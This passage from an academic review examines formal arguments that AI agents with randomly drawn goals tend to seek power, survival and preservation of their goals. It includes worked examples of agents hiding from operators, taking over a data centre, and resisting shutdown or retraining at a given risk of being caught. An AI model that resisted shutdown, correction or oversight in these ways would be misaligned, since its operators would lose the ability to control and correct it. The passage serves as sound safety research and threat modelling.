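This is about 46% for *n* = 2 and 0.7% for *n* = 10, compared with 20% and 0.1% for agents with one utility function. In most of these cases, the agent may also stay on, so its preferences alone don't determine what it will do.

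## Random utility functions in decision theory

Gallow and Tarsney study agents that choose between actions with uncertain results. Each agent has a single utility function that assigns utilities to those results, and unlike the agents in Turner and colleagues' theorems, it doesn't collect rewards along the way. Both philosophers suppose that a random process literally sets the utilities, and ask what an observer could then predict about the agent's choices. Gallow concludes that the observer could predict little about survival, resources or technology. Tarsney partly defends the claim that most goals favour power, but proves that for some choices, whether they do depends on the distribution of goals.

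### Having something and pursuing it

Gallow distinguishes whether power or resources would be useful to an agent from whether it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively at no cost, then power is useful by definition, but even birthday candles are useful if they are free. Predicting what an agent will do requires knowing whether pursuit is rational, which depends on costs, risks and alternatives.

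Thorstad makes a similar point about agents with several aims. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. A single utility function can represent all these concerns, so comparing expected utilities already takes them into account.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would be more willing to acquire resources and technology because the costs of doing so would be low for it. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so saying the costs would be low assumes something about the agent's desires, which are supposed to be unknown.

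### How Gallow draws a goal at random

Gallow considers a finite list of outcomes, each a complete way the world could be. He says that a random process samples an agent's desires randomly if it meets three conditions:

- The expected utility of every outcome, before anyone learns the agent's goal, is the same number, μ.
- The utility of an outcome is as likely to be above μ by any given amount as it is to be below μ by that amount.
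- The utilities of some outcomes give no information about the utilities of others.

Independent uniform draws between 0 and 1 meet these conditions, and so do independent draws from a bell curve.

He also assumes that an outcome includes which action the agent took, so no two actions can lead to the same outcome. He calls this a "grand world" decision. Without this assumption, some actions could never be uniquely best. For example, if an agent can bring about any outcome for certain, it never does strictly better by gambling among them. In a grand-world decision, the agent might prefer the gamble because it likes not knowing what will happen.

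In Gallow's sense, the agent is biased towards an action if it would choose that action with a probability above 1/*N* when *N* actions are available. This is a low standard, since with ten actions a probability of 11% is enough.

### Any two actions are equally likely to be better

Proposition 3 in Gallow's paper concerns a single choice with no later choices. If the agent's desires are sampled randomly, then for any two actions *A* and *B* with different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer *A* to *B* or *B* to *A*.

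Gallow proves this using characteristic functions, but one can also see it by pairing each goal with the goal obtained by reflecting every utility around μ. An outcome slightly better than average under the first goal is slightly worse than average under the second. If the original goal favours *A*, the reflected one favours *B*. The conditions make the two goals equally probable, so *A* and *B* are equally likely to be favoured.

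The pairing relies on utilities being symmetric around their average. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown or take an even gamble between two other outcomes. Under Gallow's conditions, it accepts shutdown with probability 1/2. If instead each outcome's utility exceeds *x* with probability *e*⁻ˣ, so that most utilities are low and a few are very high, the probability falls to (2/3)², or about 44%. If the distribution is reversed, so that a few outcomes are very bad, the probability rises to about 56%.

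It follows from Proposition 3 that no action in a one-off choice can have more than a 50% chance of being best, because it must at least beat any one of its rivals. There is also a minimum. Proposition 5 in Gallow's paper implies that each of *n* actions is best with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}.$$

This is 25% for three actions and 12.5% for four. The action has an even chance of having higher expected utility than any given alternative. Learning that it beats one alternative is evidence that its expected utility is high, which can only raise its chance of beating the next.

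### A bias towards leaving less to chance

Between these limits, an action's chance of being best depends on how unpredictable its results are. Gallow shows this for the case in which all the utilities come from the same bell curve. The observer's uncertainty about the expected utility of action *A* is then proportional to

$$\|P_A\|=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where *P*ₐ(*W*) is the probability of outcome *W* if the agent takes action *A*. This number is 1 if the result is certain, and it gets smaller as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Averaging over many outcomes tends to cancel out their good and bad points, so the expected utility is usually close to μ. An action with a certain result is more likely to be either very good or very bad, and with several rivals an action usually has to be very good to be best.

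Gallow illustrates this with three actions whose chances of being best are about 38%, 33% and 29%. The following choice produces the same percentages.

| Action | Equally likely results | ‖*P*‖ | Probability of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| Hide from the operators | 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| Take over a data centre | 4 | 0.5 | 29% |

In this example, the bias favours accepting shutdown. Gallow sees no reason to think that pursuing survival, resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. An agent that improves its own intelligence can't easily foresee what it will choose afterwards, so the bias may count against self-improvement. If the agent is novel and disruptive, keeping it running may also make the future less predictable than switching it off.

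### Choices that lead to more choices

When one choice leads to another, Gallow has to specify how the agent plans ahead. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and chooses its next step accordingly. The two can choose differently if the agent expects to abandon the best plan. In one of his examples, a paperclip-loving agent gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning a prediction about its next choice, because it expects that knowing the prediction would make it lose even more. The example assumes that the agent treats its own choices as evidence about the prediction. If nothing like this occurs and the agent's desires don't change, both methods recommend the same choices.

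Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it and end the game or wait. If there are ten prizes and the agent's utility for each is drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent waits on the first day 90% of the time, because nine of the ten plans begin by waiting. The calculation is the same for the agent that can accept shutdown or stay on and choose among nine other endings.

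The bias towards having more choices doesn't always protect the agent. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If it can play at most two rounds, and the utility of each possible ending is an independent draw from a bell curve, the agent plays the first round about 64% of the time. This is because playing allows it to stop after one round or continue to a second, and a randomly drawn goal is as likely to favour dying as surviving.

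The remaining bias is towards keeping the agent's present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, but can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose *a*. If it cares only about which of the two it gets, keeping its desires is better for the half of all goals that rank *b* higher, and the change makes no difference for the other half. If it may also care about the change itself, there are three outcomes to compare: changing its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *a*, and keeping them and getting *b*. When the utilities of these outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two thirds of the time.

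Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, and he notes that it could make an agent resist being shut down for retraining. It isn't universal, since an agent might want only to press a particular button as often as possible, even though pressing it changes what the agent wants. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* objects more generally that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result is narrower than the claim that paper rejects, because it gives only the probability that keeping one's desires has the higher expected utility in a particular decision.

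### Why Gallow finds the biases too weak

Gallow gives two reasons why these biases don't make catastrophe the default outcome. One is that an action can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but few choose either. Similarly, a random agent might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still be unlikely to do either.

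He also doubts that the biases favour harming people. The outcome of an attempt to eliminate humanity would depend on how people responded, which might be hard to predict. Other agents often force an agent to make decisions, so it might face fewer choices in a world without people. People might also help the agent get what it wants. Gallow concludes that the danger depends on the particular decision and on future systems' desires, and he recommends empirical work on those desires.

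The second reason is stronger than the first. The bias towards keeping choices open can be very large, as with the 90% in the prizes example. In such cases, Gallow's argument depends on a difference between keeping choices open and gaining power over people. How likely an action must be before it causes concern also depends on the stakes. Tarsney remarks that an even chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

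### What readers of the draft objected to

Several readers of an online draft objected to the independence condition, arguing that outcomes with shared features should usually have similar utilities. One suggested a distribution in which similar worlds have correlated values. When a different reader doubted that the models matched reality, Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural one he could find.

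Gallow's Proposition 3 doesn't depend on similar outcomes having unrelated values. If the utilities follow a joint normal distribution with the same mean for every outcome, two actions with different expected consequences are equally likely to be better, for almost any pattern of correlations. Reflecting a goal's utilities around the mean reverses which action is better, and the reflected goal is as probable as the original.

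The biases depend on how strongly the utilities of different outcomes are correlated. If the utilities of a gamble's two possible results have a correlation of 0.9, their average varies almost as much as the utility of a single outcome, so the gamble has almost no disadvantage compared with a certain result. The advantage of having more choices also shrinks, as it did with Dreamland. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose among nine endings, whose utilities have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with the utility of shutdown. If the utilities are drawn from a bell curve, shutdown is best about 37% of the time, compared with 10% if all the utilities are independent. An observer who thinks the endings are similar should therefore make less confident predictions than Gallow's examples suggest.

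Another reader objected that Proposition 3 compares plans one at a time, whereas predicting whether agents will improve their technology requires comparing all the plans that begin with doing so to all the plans that don't.

For example, suppose an agent either improves its technology or does nothing, and then gives ten yes/no commands. With better technology, each command sets a different switch, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible results. Without it, the result depends only on how many times the agent says yes, so there are only 11. If each result's utility is an independent draw from the same distribution, improving the technology is the best first step about 99% of the time. Yet any one of the 1,024 results is equally likely to be better or worse than any one of the 11.

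Gallow replied that two of his biases work against each other in cases like the one this reader had in mind. An action that provides more choices later is the first step in more plans, which makes it more likely to be best, but those plans may leave more to chance, which makes them less likely to be best. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger. As in the lamp example, the answer also depends on what the agent values. If the agent cares about the exact sequence of commands, the 99% becomes 50%.

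Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the strength of convergence arguments an open question. They read Gallow as showing that some of the traditional arguments may fail in standard decision theory, at least if we know nothing about the goals of AI systems.

### Tarsney's conditions and three strengths of convergence

Tarsney compares situations, such as being switched off or having more resources, taking into account everything the agent could go on to do in each. His agents move through finite decision trees that branch at every choice and chance event. Each path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes, and each strategy produces a lottery over these outcomes. A situation therefore gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from. The set includes mixtures of lotteries, because the agent can pick between strategies at random.

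His distribution over utility functions must meet the three conditions given earlier. It must be *symmetric* between outcomes, *regular* (every region of the cube with nonzero volume has nonzero probability), and *almost surely non-uniform* (agents with no preferences have probability zero).

Tarsney's conditions allow correlated utilities and distributions in which most outcomes are bad and a few are very good. Gallow's conditions exclude both, but they allow utilities to vary more for some outcomes than for others, which Tarsney's symmetry condition rules out.

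Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between two situations, one of which ranks higher on some measure of power. The agent tosses a coin if it has no preference. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the other, strict if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked situation, and absolute if it chooses that situation with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every permitted distribution.

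### Four ways to rank power

Informally, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney makes this precise in four ways.

| Relation | What the more powerful situation provides | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery available in the other, plus at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery available in the other, with room to adjust each one in every direction | Absolute |
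| Permuted inclusion | A copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, plus at least one more lottery | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, with room to adjust each lottery in every direction | Strict |

Proposition 1 covers the case where one set of lotteries contains another. An agent never does worse with the larger set, because everything in the smaller set is still available, and it does better under some utility functions. The smaller set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, and it includes its own boundary. A standard theorem in geometry then implies that, for any lottery found only in the larger set, some utility function ranks that lottery above everything in the smaller set.

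Slightly changing that utility function doesn't change the preference, so the functions with this preference form a region with nonzero volume, and regularity gives that region nonzero probability. The agent therefore has some chance of preferring the larger set and no chance of preferring the smaller one. It breaks ties with a fair coin, so it chooses the larger set more than half the time.

Suppose an agent that stays on can later switch itself off with the same result as accepting shutdown now, or choose any of nine other endings. If no two endings have the same utility and each is equally likely to be the best, staying on is strictly better 90% of the time. The other 10% are ties, so an agent that splits ties evenly stays on 95% of the time. Tarsney's proposition guarantees only a probability above 50%, because regularity doesn't determine how much probability the favourable region has.

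Interiority leads to the stronger conclusion in Proposition 2. Suppose one situation gives three outcomes equal probabilities, while another lets the agent raise any one of them to 40%, leaving 30% for each of the others. Unless the agent values all three equally, it can do better in the second situation by raising the probability of its favourite. The general proof uses the same step. Starting from the best lottery in the smaller set, the agent can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one and stay inside the larger set, so the larger set always contains a strictly better lottery.

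Gallow's complaint about free birthday candles could apply to these results, since both relations describe extra abilities that an agent gets without giving anything up. Tarsney accepts that the proofs are fairly elementary but points out that they cover several familiar cases. For example, an agent that gets free information can ignore it and act as it would have anyway, so the information never removes any of its lotteries. The results also imply that some agents would take risks to gain more power.

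### What changes when the outcomes are different

The permuted relations apply to more choices because they don't require the two situations to share any outcomes. They use the same symmetry between outcomes as Turner and colleagues' theorems. Tarsney gives an example in which permuted inclusion doesn't make the more powerful situation any more likely to be chosen. In it, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose either probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 for the same outcomes.

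Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery for going up into one of the two for going down, so going down provides more power in this sense. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it has the opposite preference, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery helps only agents that would have gone down without it.

Permuted interiority rules out such cases, but agents with some goals will still prefer less power. For instance, in one situation outcome *A* might have a probability of about 80%, and the agent can adjust all the probabilities a little. In another, *B* might have a probability of exactly 80% and *A* and *C* 10% each, and the agent can't change them. The first situation gives the agent more power, but an agent that mainly wants *B* will choose the second.

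The original shutdown example, in which staying on can lead to nine outcomes other than shutdown, satisfies only permuted inclusion. Its 90% figure assumes that ties have probability zero, which Tarsney's conditions don't require. Suppose nearly all agents value nine of the ten outcomes equally and dislike the other one. A tenth of them dislike shutdown, so they stay on. The rest can get an outcome they like either way, so they choose at random with equal odds. Only about 55% of these agents stay on.

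### A choice that no ranking of power settles

All four relations leave some pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that any ranking that orders every pair makes the wrong prediction for at least one pair under some permitted distribution.

Take ten outcomes, which could be shutdown and nine other endings. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, after which the remaining nine each have a probability of 1/9. The other lets it raise any single outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. The best an agent can do depends on its goal:

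| Goal | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Utility 1 for nine outcomes, 0 for the other | 1 | 11/12 |
| Utility 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other nine | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An easily pleased agent, which objects only to one outcome such as shutdown, chooses to rule that outcome out. A hard-to-please agent, which wants only one particular ending, chooses to make that ending more likely. If 70% of agents are easily pleased and 30% are hard to please, 70% choose to rule something out. If the proportions are reversed, 70% choose to make a particular ending more likely. Both populations can be symmetric, and spreading a tiny probability over all other utility functions makes them regular without noticeably changing the result.

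More generally, if *S* is the sum of an agent's ten utilities, the two options are worth

$$\frac{S-\min u}{9}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{S+2\max u}{12}.$$

If an agent's worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1, ruling out an outcome is better than raising one exactly when the other eight outcomes' utilities average above 5/8. With independent uniform draws, this happens about 11% of the time, so about 89% of agents would rather raise an outcome. Measuring goals by volume therefore gives a clear majority, but that majority depends on how the measure distributes the intermediate utilities.

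Counting permutations doesn't help here either. Both options treat all ten outcomes alike, so all permutations of a goal (its orbit) favour the same option, but that option differs between orbits. Goals that value nine outcomes favour ruling one out, while goals that value only one favour raising its probability.

A numerical measure of power can still rank the options. Tarsney considers one that averages the highest probability the agent could give to each possible set of outcomes. By this measure, raising an outcome provides slightly more power (about 0.58 compared with 0.56). But the measure would make the wrong prediction about a population of easily pleased agents. Tarsney concludes that any definition of power that ignores how agents acquire their goals must either leave some situations unranked or fail to predict what agents will choose.

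### Near-absolute power

The difficulty disappears if one of the options is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can always get its favourite outcome, so no other situation is better for any goal. Its utility is 1 whether it likes nine outcomes or one.

Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but Tarsney points out that expected utilities change continuously with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose an agent can give any of the ten outcomes a probability of 99%, with the rest spread evenly over the others. The agent that likes only one outcome gets 0.99, far more than the 1/4 it could get by raising that outcome's probability in the earlier example. The agent that likes nine gets about 0.999, but it would still slightly prefer to rule out the outcome it dislikes, which gives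 it 1. This fits Tarsney's qualification that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or the downsides are very large.

The prediction is therefore most useful for agents with a good chance of getting almost complete control. It is less useful if many powerful agents limit one another's power, as people and institutions do now. Seeking power would then be risky, and an agent could lose things it wants, such as a quiet life.

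Even near-absolute power for one agent doesn't always leave others worse off. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all happen to want the same toppings, but each would go along with anyone who suggested something different, so each has absolute power over the order. Power is more likely to cause conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

An agent might also intrinsically dislike seeking power. Tarsney says that allowing for such preferences would prevent any goal from being absolutely convergent. He thinks the weaker forms of convergence could survive, because someone who knew nothing about the agent's goals would have no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Developers may know more than that about an agent's goals. Tarsney cautions that he hasn't shown that the goals of real AI agents are random or close to random.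 His argument doesn't rule out that these agents could predictably dislike seeking power, or have values that would make their power harmless.

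## How many goals favour power and how strongly

An agent that would take more power if it were easy to get might not pursue it if that took a lot of effort. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith points out that most people would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. But it makes little sense for most of them to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because the returns to that effort are too low.

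The prevalence of a subgoal is the share of goals, by a stated measure, that favour it. Its strength is how much an agent would give up or risk for it. The desire for a billion dollars is very prevalent, but in most people it isn't strong enough to justify years of work that will probably fail.

An argument for catastrophe needs many goals to favour power and to favour it strongly. Suppose 99% of agents would rather stay on than accept shutdown, but none of them would take even a one-in-a-thousand risk to do so. Their operators could get them all to accept shutdown by making resistance slightly dangerous. Now suppose only 1% of agents want to stay on, but these would take almost any risk to do so. Threats wouldn't deter them, but a developer who built a single agent would probably not have built one of them. Averages over goals, such as POWER, combine how many goals favour power with how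 strongly they favour it, so a large benefit to a few goals can outweigh a small loss to many.

### Staying on at a price

Tarsney considers an agent that can accept its current prospects or run a risk *p* of an outcome it dislikes for the chance of a more powerful position. If the more powerful position lets it adjust every lottery it now has in every direction, the agent will run the risk when *p* is small enough, provided it prefers some outcomes to others. How small *p* must be depends on the agent's goal, and no single risk above zero is small enough for all goals. He says it would be most interesting to calculate how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. He leaves this for future research because the calculation requires a well-motivated distribution over utilities.

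The shutdown example can show what the answer would depend on, through an original calculation that is not a published result. As before, an agent that stays on can choose among *k* other endings. But staying on now fails with probability *p*, and failure has the lowest possible utility, 0. For instance, the operators might catch the agent resisting and retrain it to work against its present goal.

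The utilities of shutdown and the *k* other endings are independent draws between 0 and 1, each with the distribution

$$\Pr(U\le x)=x^b.$$

The number *b* determines how many outcomes agents like. If *b* is 1, the draws are uniform. If *b* is 10, about half of all outcomes have a utility above 0.93, so agents like most of them. If *b* is 0.1, about half have a utility below 0.001, and agents like only a few.

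Let *S* be the utility of shutdown and *M* the utility of the best other ending. The expected utility of staying on is (1 − *p*)*M*, so the agent stays on if *S* is below that number. For a given *M*, this has probability

$$\big((1-p)M\big)^b=(1-p)^b\,M^b.$$

The remaining step is to average over *M*. All *k* endings have utilities below *x* with probability *x*ᵏᵇ, so *M*ᵇ is below *y* with probability *y*ᵏ. This is also the distribution of the largest of *k* uniform draws, which has an average of *k*/(*k* + 1). The share of goals that favour staying on is therefore

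$$(1-p)^b\cdot\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

With nine other endings, the shares are as follows.

| Risk of failure | *b* = 10 (most outcomes liked) | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.1 (few outcomes liked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 81% | 89% | 90% |
| 10% | 31% | 81% | 89% |
| 50% | 0.09% | 45% | 84% |

All three distributions treat shutdown and the nine other endings alike, and they give exactly the same result when staying on carries no risk. At a 10% risk of failure, they give different answers to whether most goals favour staying on. An easily pleased agent probably likes shutdown almost as much as its favourite ending, so it has little to gain from taking the risk and a lot to lose. A hard-to-please agent probably gets almost nothing from shutdown, so it has little to lose by staying on. The same difference between agents prevented Tarsney from ranking every pair of situations by power.

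The formula also separates the number of endings from the risk an agent would accept to stay on. Increasing *k* from 9 to 999 raises the share of easily pleased agents that would accept a 10% risk only from 31% to 35%. The highest risk an agent would accept is 1 − *S*/*M*. Among agents that would stay on if there were no risk, *k* has no effect on this maximum, which averages 1/(*b* + 1), or about 9% when *b* is 10 and 91% when *b* is 0.1. In this example, a theorem about how many futures an agent keeps open by staying on is therefore very little help in predicting how much the agent would risk for them.

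The figures also depend on how bad failure is. If the utility of failure is another independent uniform draw instead of 0, 70% of goals favour staying on at a 50% risk, compared with 45% in the table. We also can't tell from the example which value of *b* would suit real AI agents, or whether their utilities would follow this kind of distribution.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

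Thorstad distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Goal realization: certain things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, to an extent that amounts to an existential catastrophe.

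Bostrom inferred goal pursuit from goal realization, but the argument for catastrophe needs catastrophic goal pursuit. Thorstad pursues money to the extent of hoping for a monthly salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. Hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most of them find ruling the world unappealing.

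The formal results stop at different points.

| Result | What it shows | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues on POWER | States with more options have at least as much POWER for most distributions | Goal realization |
| Turner and colleagues on optimal actions | Optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown | Goal pursuit, for those subgoals |
| Gallow on sequences of choices | Random agents are biased towards keeping their choices open and their desires unchanged | Goal pursuit, for those subgoals |
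| Tarsney on inclusion and interiority | Random agents tend to choose more power, and some would run a risk for it | Goal pursuit, with the strength left open |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares on resources | An agent strips a region if it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there | Catastrophic goal pursuit, but only for agents with suitable weights |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closest to addressing how strongly goals favour power, because their third theorem compares what an agent gains with what it gives up. Thorstad (2024) accepts that a premise about such trade-offs, if true, might establish catastrophic goal pursuit. But the premise would do so because of how the agent weighs people against other things, not because most goals share a subgoal.

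Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown belongs at a later stage of the argument. A tendency to avoid shutdown helps explain why operators don't simply switch off an agent that is trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't explain why the agent is trying to do that. A tendency to seek POWER doesn't explain it either, since an agent might seek POWER to benefit humanity or save the whales. He adds that a bias towards keeping options open isn't a bias towards making them as secure as possible, so an agent with that bias wouldn't necessarily remove everyone who might someday close one off.

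Some people argue for catastrophic goal pursuit on the grounds that developers will deploy misaligned agents. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that gives slightly too much weight to whether people drink green tea is misaligned, but not in a way that threatens anybody. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent treats disempowering people as much less bad than it is. In rapid swamping, the agent gives some other goal so much weight that achievable progress towards it outweighs the badness of disempowering people.

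Benson-Tilsen and Soares's world of bits can illustrate both underweighting and swamping. The agent burns the human region's bits if it gives that region less than half the weight of the other one. This can happen through underweighting, when the human region's weight is low. It can also happen through swamping, when the human region's weight stays at 1 but the other region's rises above 2, even though the agent cares about the human region as much as before. Thorstad overstates what the argument needs when he says that agents would have to be "utterly unconcerned" with the consequences, because they need only care enough about something else.

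### What it means to promote a goal

Nearly all philosophers accept that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. On this view, Bostrom's conclusion requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that we can't assess this claim without an account of what promoting a goal is, and that the accounts philosophers have developed don't support it.

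The most natural account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. But more likely than what? Sharadin goes through three possible baselines and finds a counterexample to each:

- Doing nothing. Suppose an applicant will get a job only if he does nothing at all. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.
- Not doing the action in question. Suppose that writing to the head of the department guarantees him the job, but that if he didn't do that, he would write to the dean, which also guarantees it. Writing to the head of the department then makes no difference to the probability, even though it ensures success.
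- The probability just beforehand. Suppose an academic has a 95% chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. Since he'll probably publish regularly, his chance of tenure is about 91% before he decides. Publishing sporadically would then count as working against his goal, although it is far better than not publishing.

Sharadin's preferred solution is to compare one action directly with another. Publishing sporadically rather than never promotes getting tenure, but publishing sporadically rather than regularly doesn't. Claims about resources then need a comparison too. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but the resulting reason to acquire them is dangerous only if the agent has to choose between those two extremes. Sharadin suggests that people could avoid that situation by guaranteeing every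 agent a basic income. He rejects the much more worrying claim that acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones promotes almost any goal. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class is better off without the million.

Sharadin also considers an account based on fit, in which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. Counting another grain of sand promotes the goal of counting every grain on a beach, but owning more resources doesn't by itself promote that goal. This account on its own seems too narrow to test Bostrom's claim, because it also excludes many ordinary means, such as filling a car with fuel, which doesn't bring the car closer to its destination. Sharadin notes that supporters of the account usually combine it with one based on probability,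 which brings back the need for a comparison.

Bostrom's examples are often open-ended goals, such as calculating as many decimals of pi as possible, for which more resources might always help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. Like Gallow, he distinguishes having resources from pursuing them, since trying to get extreme resources is harder and could fail in more damaging ways.

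Defenders of convergence could reply that even in the gum example, a million dollars might raise the buyer's chances very slightly, because he could hire someone to go in his place if he sprained his ankle on the way. Perhaps extreme resources help a little with nearly every goal. More goals would then give an agent some reason to seek extreme resources, but that reason could still be very weak. Suppose moderate resources give an agent a 99.99% chance of success and extreme resources would give it 99.999%. By Sharadin's comparative test, getting the extra resources promotes the goal. Yet the agent would accept no more than about a one-in-11,000 risk of total failure to get them. In a note, Sharadin says that reasons of this kind are probably very weak, although his main argument is about whether they exist.

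Expected utility theory already compares each action with its alternatives, so it doesn't need a separate account of promotion. Sharadin's criticism therefore doesn't undermine Gallow's and Tarsney's results, but it does undermine the step from "more resources would be useful" to "an agent would have reason to take as much as it could".

### When power is cheap

Carlsmith argues that power is extremely useful for achieving objectives, "almost by definition". So an agent that plans in pursuit of objectives its designers didn't intend will generally have an incentive to gain and keep power, other things equal.

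The phrase "other things equal" sets aside what an agent must give up to gain power, as in the first row of the table. Carlsmith also addresses the other rows. He accepts that people don't usually seek much power, but attributes this largely to their circumstances: their abilities are similar to those of the people around them, laws and social pressures restrain them, and many ways of gaining power would violate their ethics. He argues that almost all of them would seek some power if they had the means to get and keep it while giving up little.

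On this view, greater capability moves an agent up the table. If *b* is 10 and there are nine other endings, most goals favour staying on once the risk of failure is below about 6%. An agent that could evade its operators with near certainty would be in that range, and how easily pleased agents are would then matter much less. But greater capability doesn't weaken an objection that comes from the agent's own values. Someone who thinks theft is wrong doesn't object to it less after becoming better at it.

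Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment that shows how resources can become useful for opposing goals. Researchers trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but gave neither team a direct reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers learned to get in using a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. But taking control of the objects took little effort, and the researchers weren't trying to discourage it. Carlsmith notes that the experiment seems to have been meant to test whether the agents would learn to use tools.

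Carlsmith treats convergence as an empirical claim that could be false for some systems. His example is an AI system that runs an electrical grid and is supposed to supply two towns. During certain storms it plans, against its designers' wishes, to supply only one. It might do this without ever considering plans that involve seeking power, or it might give such plans very low scores. Carlsmith doubts that it would be easy to keep a sophisticated agent from considering these plans, because the agent would have to keep overlooking a useful means that it understood well enough to recognise.

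### How far a desire for power would go

Low prevalence can still be worrying if the stakes are high enough. Tarsney makes this point about an even chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent, but much smaller shares can matter when there are many agents. If an attempt to stay on has a 50% risk of failure, only about one easily pleased agent in 1,100 would try. Among a thousand agents with independently drawn goals, there is a 58% chance that at least one would try. If all thousand are copies of one system and share its goal, the chance is only 0.09%, but all of them would try if any did.

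Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that humanity has only a few ways to survive powerful AI. Rory Svarc objected that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. States also seek power, but they don't generally destroy their competitors, perhaps because they value the welfare of people elsewhere at least a little.

Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to this, but they argue that peace between states relies partly on deterrence, which works only if each side can do serious damage to the other. People might be unable to deter an AI system vastly more powerful than they are, which would remove what keeps *p* high in the example. Cappelen and colleagues are also considering the risk over thousands of years, long enough that states might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe.

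Their other reply is that a desire for power or survival would be more likely to lead to catastrophe if people treated AI systems badly, for instance by constantly destroying them and replacing them with better ones, taking the products of their labour and frustrating most of their goals. Suppose, in the example with a 10% risk of failure, that poor treatment also makes accepting shutdown 10% less valuable to every agent. This exactly cancels the effect of the risk, since both sides of the comparison shrink by the same proportion. Among easily pleased agents, the share that would stay on rises from 31% back to 90%. Better treatment would have the opposite effect, which suggests a way to reduce the danger without changing what the agents want.

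Cappelen and colleagues break the risk into three estimates: how likely AI systems are to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat them very badly, and how likely a catastrophe would be if both happened. They don't give numbers, but estimates of 50%, 20% and 30% would imply a 3% chance of catastrophe by this route. That is enough for their argument, which uses convergence as one of several considerations and needs it only to lower the probability that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome would require a much higher figure.

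## From reward functions to trained decision-makers

A developer sets an agent's final goal only indirectly, by choosing a reward function, a training method and some tasks, and the resulting goal may be hard to identify. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies and left learned policies to future work. Two later papers try to cover learned policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training.

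### Retargetable decision rules

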